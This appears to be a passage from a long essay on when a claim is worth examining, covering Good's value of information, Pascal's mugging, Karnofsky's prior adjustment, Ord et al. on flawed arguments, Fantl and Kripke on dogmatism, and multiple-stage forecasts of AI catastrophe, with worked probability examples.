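Reading takes time, so we also need to know what the reader would do with the result. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, but ten hours with a book about fungus are not free. The rule is to examine a claim when

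chance that examining it changes the decision × gain from the better decision > cost of examining it

Suppose the expert could build up a store of resistant seed, which would take her 100 hours. If the fungus comes, the store will be worth 5,000 hours of work to her, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. She should therefore build it only if she thinks the chance of the fungus is above 2%, so a chance of 0.3% would be too low.

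If she reads the book, she has about a 5.2% chance of finding no flaw. Her probability would then be 4.6%, and building the store would gain her an average of 0.046 × 5,000 − 100, or about 129 hours. The other 94.8% of the time, she finds a flaw and carries on as before. Reading the book is therefore worth 0.052 × 129, or nearly seven hours. She should read it if it takes three hours, but not if it takes ten.

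The layperson facing the same choice about the seed store has no practical reason to read the book. It could raise his estimate from 0.3% to 0.4% at most, well short of the 2% that would change his decision. He might still read it out of curiosity.

If the store took only ten hours to build, both of them would build it at 0.3% without reading anything. A precaution that takes so little time can make sense before anyone has examined the case for it. Examining the case could still save them the work by turning up a flaw, and by the same arithmetic, the layperson's own reading would be worth about an hour.

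People usually have options between reading all of a book and ignoring it. A summary takes ten minutes to read and may show that the conclusion would not affect any decision they face. They can also ask a critic. The layperson gains nothing from ten hours alone with the book, but if he trusts the expert to report honestly, her verdict is worth nearly seven hours to him, and he can get it by email. He has to choose the critic carefully, because one who finds fault with 99% of false cases and 97% of true ones tells him almost nothing by doing so.

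Checking one premise can take even less time. Suppose the whole book takes the expert ten hours to read, but its argument rests on one measurement of how fast the fungus spreads, which she can check in half an hour. This check would expose 70% of false cases and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. She would have rejected these cases anyway if she had read to the end. She needs the remaining nine and a half hours only about 30% of the time, so her average time falls from ten hours to about 3.4. This can make it worthwhile to start at the weakest point of a book that was not worth reading from the first page.

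One person's reading can also serve many others. If a thousand growers face the same choice about seed, reading the book may not be worth each grower's time, but the verdict is worth thousands of hours to the group. Each grower can sensibly decline to read it, as long as someone competent reads it.

### High stakes and Pascal's mugging

If the store were worth five million hours instead of 5,000, it would be worth building at a much lower probability, and a long examination would be easy to justify. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a warning needs less support to deserve attention when the possible harm is greater. Its main example is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching, but officials overrode them. The engineers had only rough judgements, not large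 statistical trials, to support their warning. But since doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks usually have to work with such judgements.

If we push this principle far enough, it leads to an absurd result known as Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you decide by multiplying the tiny probability that he is telling the truth by the number of victims, he can always name a number large enough to make paying look better.

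Someone could hand you a 900-page manuscript and say that a trillion lives depend on your reading it. The size of the number gives you no reason to believe him, since a liar can say "a trillion" as easily as "a thousand". Nobody has time to read every such manuscript, and if two authors both claim that a trillion lives are at stake, the number doesn't help you choose between them. You have to consider which claim is more likely to be true, and whether you could tell. Large stakes are therefore a reason to examine a claim only if the claim is also plausible enough to justify multiplying its probability by the stakes.

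*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the mugging objection for AI by noting that the stated probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied similarly to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had doubted that anyone could tell whether a charity reduces the chance of doom by about one part in 10^17 or by something vastly smaller, as the argument from tiny probabilities would require. Alexander agreed that the argument is shaky and added that people worried about AI seldom use it.

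### Karnofsky's adjustment

Some people do reason like the mugger's victim. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, described meeting many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He thought they were treating a rough guess as a measurement.

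The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by their reviews, but it gives each beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. Three reviews could easily be a fluke, so the formula leaves the first beer close to average.

Karnofsky proposed doing the same with estimates of how much good an action does. We begin with a prior, a bell curve (or normal distribution) describing how much good such actions usually do. We then treat the new estimate as a measurement with some error. If the prior is centred on zero, the adjusted estimate is

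estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Standard deviation measures how widely values spread. Karnofsky's charts use a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 8. It falls to 5 if the error's standard deviation is 1, and to about 0.1 if it is 10.

He then applied this to the mugger. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the true value could easily be zero or twice as much, so the error has a standard deviation of X as well. The formula gives

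X / (X² + 1)

which is just under 1/X when X is large. The more the mugger threatens, the less attention he deserves. Karnofsky thought this was right, since a threat to hurt one person is more believable than a threat to hurt a hundred. By contrast, someone who allows a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is worthless still values the action at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit.

Karnofsky did not think anyone could calculate the right prior for charities. He trusted his intuitions more than the model and said he would keep his objection even if the model was flawed. In the model, each unrelated line of evidence reduces the error, which is why having several is so useful. He also worried that people who take huge estimates literally have little reason to pay for sceptical research, just when they need it most. If they believe trying to control the weather is worth more than anything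 else, they will spend their money on that rather than on finding out whether it works.

### Thick tails

Karnofsky's use of a bell curve makes his result stronger than it might otherwise be. A normal prior gives less than one chance in ten thousand to values four or more standard deviations above the centre. It treats a value ten standard deviations away as about 10^22 times less probable than one at the centre, so it practically rules out large values before anyone examines them. Kaas objected that such a prior would have led to false predictions, quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, who noted that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich countries.

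The alternative is a prior with thick tails, where very large values are rare but not nearly impossible. Kaas considered one in which a charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance that it saves x or more is (10/x)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Multiplying each number of lives by its probability gives 1 and 0.1. The result is ten times smaller for the more extravagant claim, so evidence only ten times as strong would make up the difference.

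The last column of this table shows Karnofsky's own example with a thick-tailed prior, the Cauchy distribution. This distribution looks like a bell curve near the centre, but the chance of a value above x falls only in proportion to 1/x.

| Claimed value | Giving the claim a 0.01% chance | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
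| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value levels off above zero as the threat grows. With a thicker tail it keeps rising, so you would pay the mugger, and with a thinner tail it eventually falls. Karnofsky thought most thick-tailed priors would still support his conclusion, and that the crucial question was whether the chance of having an impact of X or more falls faster than X rises. He rejected priors for which it does not, because they lead to strange results.

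Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that we can't choose one just because it leads to sensible decisions. As a test, he proposed imagining a coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we can protect, and is otherwise fair. If you would start to believe in that future after forty heads in a row, your prior can't be much below one in a trillion, since 2^40 is about a trillion. There are also other ways to refuse the mugger, such as limiting how much any outcome can matter.

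The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, paid for Kaas's essay, so it had an interest in the answer. In the discussion below the essay, Kaas agreed that Karnofsky had never claimed to rule out charities that work on human survival. Karnofsky had only rejected the argument that any chance at all is enough. His adjustment is convincing against a mugger with no evidence, but much less so against a detailed case that nobody has checked, because we find out how large the error is by checking.

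### When the argument for a tiny probability is wrong

Sceptics can also put too much trust in a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a reader whose only information about some catastrophe is a scientific report that puts its chance at one in a billion. They pointed out that this figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the reader needs

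P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The second part of the formula then contributes one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the total estimated probability therefore comes from the possibility of a mistake.

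Ord and colleagues had evidence that one in 1,000 is not too pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Careful physicists make mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

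Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to reach an estimate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers did find a flaw, after the machine had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but anyone able to make the argument must live on a planet that has survived. The researchers corrected for this and still found the risk negligible.

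Several independent arguments give more assurance than a single argument made more precise. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. It is hard to believe that anyone's reasoning is that reliable. But the study this physicist co-wrote makes three arguments for safety. The first is that such holes should evaporate. The second is that if they did not, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced holes that got stuck in planets and stars. The third is that even if both of those arguments failed, any hole that could eat the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-1,000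 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion.

The same doubt applies to extremely confident predictions of disaster. Someone who claims to be 99.9999% sure of one has to allow for a mistake in their own argument, which lowers that figure. Ord and colleagues also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel.

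They also applied the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million. In the comments on his post, Karnofsky objected that this was the kind of adjustment he had warned against, a fixed discount applied no matter how extreme the claim is. Ord answered that their method was consistent with probability theory, and that in such cases the right prior is neither normal nor log-normal (a skewed relative of the bell curve). An accelerator either destroys the Earth or does not, so it is hard to see how a bell curve would describe the possibilities.

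The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument for safety fails. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know it. In their example for the Large Hadron Collider, it would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable, and they thought it bold to assume this without a substantial argument. But when a reassuring argument fails, we are left with the probability we had without it. For example, finding an error in a proof that the moon will not turn into a swan should not make us worry that it will.

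### Is 1% a modest guess?

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a related complaint about predictions covering millions or billions of years. Many people who want to prioritise preventing human extinction say that the risk is high and that humanity's future is enormously valuable. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the first claim undermines the second. Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the danger from this century would add only one century to that average.

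The gain becomes enormous if this century is dangerous but later ones are safe. The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is passing through such a short dangerous period. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is improbable to begin with and has too little evidence to support it. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that it doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average.

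Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objected that the 1% came without any new argument. He compared the reply to Pascal's wager. If we may assume some chance of a god who rewards believers, we may equally assume some chance of one who punishes them. He also imagined a "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he would give it a probability below 10^-100. Like Kahn and Wiener's thousand possibilities, detailed stories about the far future mostly exclude one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities.

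The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the largest values make four claims:

- The risk of extinction this century is around 10–20%.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low for a million or even a billion years.

If someone gives the first of four claims a 10% chance, and each later claim a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000. Thorstad did not think it obvious that the right figure was near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

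He added that people can't keep using this reply. They may assign 1% to the time of perils, 1% to a huge future population and 1% to the moral theory that tells them to care, but each use divides the expected value by 100. Eight uses bring the probability down to 10^-16, which is below the 5 × 10^-16 level at which the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore a possibility.

Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his 1% was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis somewhat credible. His logical point was that an inconclusive case can still leave a probability large enough to matter, so Thorstad had not settled the question by calling the case for the time of perils "inconclusive". He also thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils.

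Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" is not a reason to ignore a claim when the stakes are high. The expert on crop disease would build her seed store at a probability of 4.6%. But as Thorstad says, 1% is a substantial claim about the world and needs support. Ord and colleagues supported part of their estimate with retraction rates and known blunders, which show how often careful arguments fail. Nobody has a comparable record for guesses about the next billion years. One commenter said he would probably side with Yetter-Chappell if Thorstad wanted a figure below about one in 10,000. Someone has to examine the four claims to choose between 1%, one in 10,000 and 10^-15.

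## Can it be reasonable to reject an argument you cannot refute?

A reader may follow every step of an argument about the next hundred years, or the next billion, find no mistake and still not believe the conclusion. Several writers have defended this response as sensible, at least for some people and some subjects, even though it looks like stubbornness.

### When being convinced tells you little

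In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls reading a lot of false history when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so plainly right to him that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he was amazed that he had ever believed Velikovsky. The answers to the rebuttals then convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times as he kept reading.

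Alexander stopped being persuaded when he read other cranks. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but at most one of the four could be true, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

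For a reader who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. Alexander says that he would agree that a new theory of the Bronze Age made complete sense, yet refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that it was right. But a ratio of 1 leaves a 2% chance at 2%, so it doesn't justify ruling the theory out. The rebuttals had convinced him just as easily, so being convinced by them was no better evidence. He had to rely on the professors, who had spent their careers checking one another's claims against archaeological finds. There are no such finds from the year 2300, so a reader who gives up on judging arguments about it has much less to rely on.

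Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks less educated people are right to refuse any belief that sounds weird, because a politician or a crooked businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. Doctors protect themselves similarly when they ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them and combined the results. Even the cleverest people he knows are selective about which arguments they accept. According to the doomsday argument, our place in the order of human births implies that humanity will probably not last much longer. Alexander has never heard a coherent objection to it, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

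He also sees a drawback to this kind of helplessness. People who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A law student commenting on his essay gave an example in favour of rejecting convincing arguments. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. The student had found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student could not tell whether Butler's Catholicism, his bad temper or luck had led him to the right answer.

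Cegłowski was delighted to find Alexander's essay. He recalls on Idle Words that he used to drive home through the Vermont woods at night listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about superintelligent machines gave him the same feeling. He knows that an hour of talk could persuade him of almost anything, so he advises looking at the visitors' robes and compound. The visitors will also have a brilliant argument for ignoring the robes, but he has no more reason to trust his reaction to that one.

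### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

Take two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero. Since a = b, it follows that a² = ab. Subtract b² from both sides and factorise:

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Now cancel (a − b), which leaves a + b = b. Since a and b are equal, 2b = b, so 2 = 1, and therefore 1 = 0. A pupil who can't find the mistake still knows that there is one. (The cancelling divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.)

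The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, begins with cases like this and argues that the same happens with controversial questions. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" when you have spent time on it, find each step compelling, and have at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. In his view, people who know that vaccines don't cause autism can still know it after meeting such an argument to the contrary. He asks which would be the greater miracle, that a well-supported belief is false or that somebody clever has devised a misleading argument he can't fault, which happens to him all the time. He also quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who thought this kind of dogmatism was unusually modest, because you attribute your failure to find the flaw to your own limitations.

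The main step in Fantl's argument is that a layperson who is right should still expect to come across an apparently flawless argument that he is wrong. On any controversial question, clever people are constructing arguments for the wrong side, and many of these use methods that a layperson can't check. Because he should expect to meet such an argument, meeting one is only weak evidence against him. Oddly, this means that ignorance can protect knowledge. A person with no training in statistics can dismiss a statistical case for telepathy even if he can't find a flaw in it, but a statistician who can't find one has more reason to worry, just as the plant scientist learned more than the layperson from finding no flaw in the book about wheat.

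Fantl concludes that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not be willing to let it reduce your confidence, and that in many ordinary situations you shouldn't engage with it at all. He allows that someone who barely knows something may stop knowing it after meeting a good argument against it. He also discusses a harder case from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in which you studied the economics of government spending carefully fifteen years ago but then became busy with a job and a family. A quick search now turns up hundreds of books and articles you haven't read, some of which challenge your view. Ballantyne thinks your old opinion is no longer rational in many such cases. Fantl thinks knowledge survives more often than Ballantyne allows.

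G. E. Moore, a philosopher at Cambridge, gave an older version of this reply. Some philosophers argued from premises about knowledge to the conclusion that nobody can know there is an external world. Moore answered that he was more certain that he had a hand than that all their premises were true, so he rejected a premise. As *One Man’s Modus Ponens* explains, the same logical connection can support either side:

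- A is true, and A implies B, so B is true.
- B is false, and A implies B, so A is false.

Someone who gives this reply has to trust the premises less after seeing what they imply, because a valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. If he gives each of four premises a 95% chance, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so he must give the conclusion at least 80%. To give it only 1%, his doubts about the four premises must add up to at least 99%, or about 25% each on average, so he can't still say that every premise is nearly certain.

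He may also be wrong to find the conclusion absurd. *One Man's Modus Ponens* illustrates this with two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If you assume that the square root of 2 is a fraction, you can prove that some whole number is both even and odd, so mathematicians reject the assumption. If you assume that −1 has a square root, you can prove that some number is not positive, negative or zero, but mathematicians kept that assumption and accepted a new kind of number.

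The essay also warns that Moore's reply can become an excuse for fanaticism. Fantl describes a murderer who finds somebody else's fingerprints on the weapon and can't explain them, but still knows that he did it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a similar comparison in defense of religious faith. He thought that a Christian's faith in the resurrection could withstand the evidence of biology, just as an innocent man's memory that he did not commit a crime can withstand strong public evidence against him.

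Moore could look at his hand, and the murderer remembers the murder. People who are sure that humanity will or won't still be around in 2200 have only base rates, general knowledge of how the world works and a feeling about what is normal. These can justify a low probability, but they seldom amount to the knowledge that Fantl's argument requires. People making such predictions are more like Ballantyne's out-of-date reader than the pupil who knows that 1 is not 0.

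### Long chains

Some people distrust an argument because it has too many steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reasoned this way in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent machines. He divided the predicted disaster into five stages and noted that even if each had a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance of all five going wrong would be only 59%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%.

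His own figures were lower. He gave a 90% chance that somebody builds such machines, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods then fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the machines down after a near miss, and 80% that they are able to overpower humanity:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He still thought a 2.6% risk of such a catastrophe was insane and that the world should do much more to reduce it.

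The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised a related worry about long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Multiplying probabilities doesn't solve this problem. If "collapse" means a deep recession in the second step of an argument and the end of civilisation in the third, each step may be true and the conclusion still won't follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that a lot of poor futurism relies on such shifts of meaning, but denied that the best arguments about AI do.

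Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors Yudkowsky described.

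The first is to forget how much passing one stage should change our view of the next. Suppose a wheat fungus has to get past quarantine, fungicides and resistant varieties. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that the fungus is ordinary, so that each defence has a 95% chance of stopping it, or unusually hardy, so that each has only a 25% chance. At the start, then, each defence has a 60% chance of working. If the forecaster multiplies the three 40% chances of failure, the fungus seems to have about a 6% chance of getting through. But if quarantine fails, the fungus is probably the hardy kind, and the chance that fungicides will stop it falls to 29%. When the forecaster updates after each failure, the chance that the fungus gets past all three defences is about 21%.

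The second error is to leave out other routes to the same result. As Harms pointed out, people might deliberately use an obedient machine to commit a horrific act. Bentham's Bulldog did mention this danger and gave it an 8% chance, about three times the figure from his five stages.

The third is a habit of giving every stage a middling probability, which makes anything look improbable if there are enough stages. Ten stages at 80% give about 11%, even if the forecaster chose 80% only because it sounded reasonable. Harms showed that the same habit can also make disaster look likely. If you know nothing about the year 2093, you might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent machines that year. Doing the same for every year of a century implies a 63% chance that the machines kill everyone.

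Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the accusation. He replied that people also make the reverse mistake of finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting to multiply at all. He also said that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. If he did that correctly, his multiplication was correct too. Harms objects that Bentham's Bulldog did not adjust his estimates nearly enough. Counting the steps cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on why the first safeguard would fail and whether the same cause would defeat the next. The number of steps is a good reason to start with a low probability for one particular story, but to go further, a reader has to examine the argument by studying how the steps are connected.

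### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's position resembles a paradox that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. If I know something is true, I also know that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can apparently disregard all future evidence against it.

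The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* shows how this can go badly wrong. In its example, I know my car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, says he has just seen a car exactly like mine being towed away, and I conclude that his report is misleading. By the same reasoning, I can then dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and finally the empty space where I parked.

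The philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge I was relying on. Before Doug speaks, I know where my car is and can infer that any report to the contrary would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know where it is, so I can no longer use that knowledge to dismiss him. Bob Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* (2019), expressed this in probabilities. Suppose that knowing something requires at least 95% confidence, and that I begin at 96%. Fairly weak evidence can then lower my confidence below 95%. If Doug's report is fifty times as probable when someone has towed my car as when nobody has, my confidence should drop to about 32%.

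Fantl thinks his view is compatible with this answer. Doug's report would be surprising if my car were where I left it, so it should change my mind. But someone who knows that the Holocaust happened also knows that there is a large literature denying it, so one more clever pamphlet would hardly surprise them. In both cases, how much the new evidence should change my mind depends on how probable it would be if I were right.

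Kripke noticed that Harman's answer works only after the evidence has arrived. It doesn't explain why I shouldn't decide now, while I still know where my car is, never to listen to Doug. If I knew that someone outside my door would shoot me when I opened it, I could reasonably resolve to keep it shut, and it isn't clear why I shouldn't treat misleading evidence the same way.

Beddor replied with a puzzle about a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, and you can't rationally intend to do something you know will be irrational when the time comes. In the same way, Beddor argued, you can't rationally plan to ignore strong evidence if you know that ignoring it will be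 irrational once you have it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beddor extended this conclusion to plans to avoid evidence, drawing on Good's result about free evidence. Examining evidence is often not free, so the householder with dinner on the stove can still turn the robed visitors away. But he can't reasonably decide in advance that nothing they might show him, including a photograph from a major observatory, could count against his belief that no UFO is coming.

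### Do the robes still matter after the argument?

Cegłowski's householder has listened to the visitors and still judges them by their robes. MIRI agreed that we should lower our confidence in an idea when it looks crankish, but held that appearances should matter much less once we have heard the argument. Suppose two people both look like cranks, but one has no good reason to expect UFOs to land in Greenland in the next hundred years, while the other has good reasons to expect machines that can match human intelligence. After hearing both, we should judge them mainly on their reasons. MIRI also gave the example of the Wright brothers. Plenty of people had wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason would have lost, and making a better bet required some physics and engineering.

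In terms of probability, MIRI's claim is that

P(claim is true | argument and robes) ≈ P(claim is true | argument)

This holds for a listener who can judge the argument well. An engineer who can calculate the lift of a wing doesn't need to know what the Wrights were wearing. But a listener whom any smooth talker could persuade learns almost nothing from the talk, so the robes are some of the best evidence he has. They also help him guess what the visitors may have left out. So MIRI's advice is right for people who can check an argument. Cegłowski's advice is right for himself, if he is as easy to persuade as he says, but it would do the most harm if people who can check an argument followed it too.

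MIRI also complained that remarks about appearance work equally well against true and false claims. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, we can mock both for being clowns, but only the second can be criticized for making a claim that implies 0 = 1. A clown suit may still be some evidence against a claim if clowns are wrong more often than accountants, but it doesn't help us decide which of the two clowns to believe.

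The same problem arises with claims that are extraordinary and true. Norman Borlaug was an agronomist who bred high-yielding wheat, and people often credit him with saving a billion lives. MIRI imagined that he had predicted this himself. A critic could have replied that hardly anyone in history had ever done such a thing, but that reply would have applied equally to Borlaug and to any crank. Rejecting every such claim does little harm when the claims are easy to test, because the tests can correct us. MIRI thought this approach was fatally flawed when tests are hard to run. Whether humanity will survive the next century is about as hard to test as any claim can be.

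### The Paris Academy's refusal

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining proposed perpetual motion machines. It also stopped examining proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems. The most famous of these is squaring the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle.

The Academy gave its reasons in its published history for that year. A force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause, so a perpetual-motion machine would fail even if it had no friction. More than seventy years of submissions on squaring the circle had shown that the people who sent them did not understand the problem. The Academy added that some inventors had ruined their families by pursuing these projects.

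The Academy did not have a proof for everything it refused. Physicists established the conservation of energy only in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved only in 1882 that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. But the Academy's members had other good grounds. They were experts, and they or their predecessors had examined many earlier submissions. They could also say what was wrong with the whole class, since every perpetual-motion machine, however ingenious, has to break the same law. The rule was also narrow. An eccentric inventor could still submit a better pump.

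It isn't reasonable to reject a prediction because it sounds like religion. As MIRI observed, religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and we have to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart. Predictions of disaster also don't all share the same error. Someone who read about Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine and decided to ignore every later environmental warning would have ignored the projections of global temperature, most of which turned out to be about right.

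## Does rejecting a claim unexamined count as evaluating it?

The Paris Academy could say what was wrong with a perpetual-motion machine without examining it. Someone who turns away a prediction about the year 2200 because it sounds apocalyptic usually can't do that. There is a short argument that such a person has not evaluated the prediction at all:

1. People who use a screening heuristic go by features that true and false claims of the same kind have in common.
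2. So they would have given this claim the same answer if it had been true.
3. If they would have given the same answer either way, their answer is no evidence about whether this particular claim is true.
4. Their answer therefore tells us about the kind of claim and nothing about this one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gave an example that fits the first two steps. Somebody writes a novel in which an asteroid destroys modern civilisation, and a reviewer might call it dystopian and apocalyptic and attribute it to the author's inability to deal with a complex technological society. Yudkowsky called this literary criticism. Estimating the annual chance of an impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record, and "No amount of literary criticism can put a number on it." If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth,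 an accurate account of the consequences would sound just as apocalyptic, and the reviewer could make the same remarks.

The third step follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. A person who dismisses every apocalyptic prediction will dismiss this one with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The ratio is therefore 1, so the dismissal does not change the odds that the prediction is true.

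The first step doesn't always hold. No perpetual-motion machine works, so a member of the Academy who rejected a claim to have built one because of its type was relying on a feature that only false claims have. More often, the feature is only more common among false claims. If 60% of false long-range predictions sound apocalyptic and only 20% of true ones do, then learning that a prediction sounds apocalyptic should cut the odds that it is true to a third of what they were. But a reader can make that adjustment only once, and she can't use the feature to tell a true prediction from a false one that sounds equally apocalyptic.

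The argument also applies to some people who do read. The layperson with the book about wheat would have found no flaw 80% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so his approval depended little on whether the fungus was coming. To evaluate a claim, a person has to do something that would probably have led to a different answer if the facts had been different.

### Rules that are almost always right

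Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes a security guard at a pillow shop. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock painted with a reassuring message. Alexander also describes a doctor who tells every patient that the trouble will pass. She is nearly always right too, but she misses two or three cancers over her career. Shops hire guards and patients see doctors because of the rare exceptions.

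Suppose people make 1,000 startling claims, of which one is true. Someone who always answers "no" is right 999 times but misses the true one. Someone who examines every claim flags 50 as worth taking seriously, including the true one. She is wrong about the other 49, so she is right only 951 times.

Counting right answers is a poor way to compare the two. A person who picked 50 claims at random to flag as true would judge about 949 of the 1,000 correctly, almost as many as the examiner, but would have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the true claim. The examiner has raised the chance that a flagged claim is true from 0.1% to 2%, and someone else can now study 50 claims more closely instead of 1,000.

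We can see her advantage if we score probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Under the logarithmic score, a person who gave every claim a probability of 0.1% would have a total penalty of about 7.9. The examiner would have a total penalty of about 4.9 if she gave 2% to each claim she had flagged and zero to the rest. Someone who gave zero to all 1,000 claims would have an infinite penalty.

That doesn't always make her the better adviser. If people act on all 50 warnings, they take 49 unnecessary precautions, and some precautions do harm, as when staff move frail patients out of the path of a hurricane that never arrives. Her advice is better only if missing the true claim would be worse than the 49 false alarms and her own work put together.

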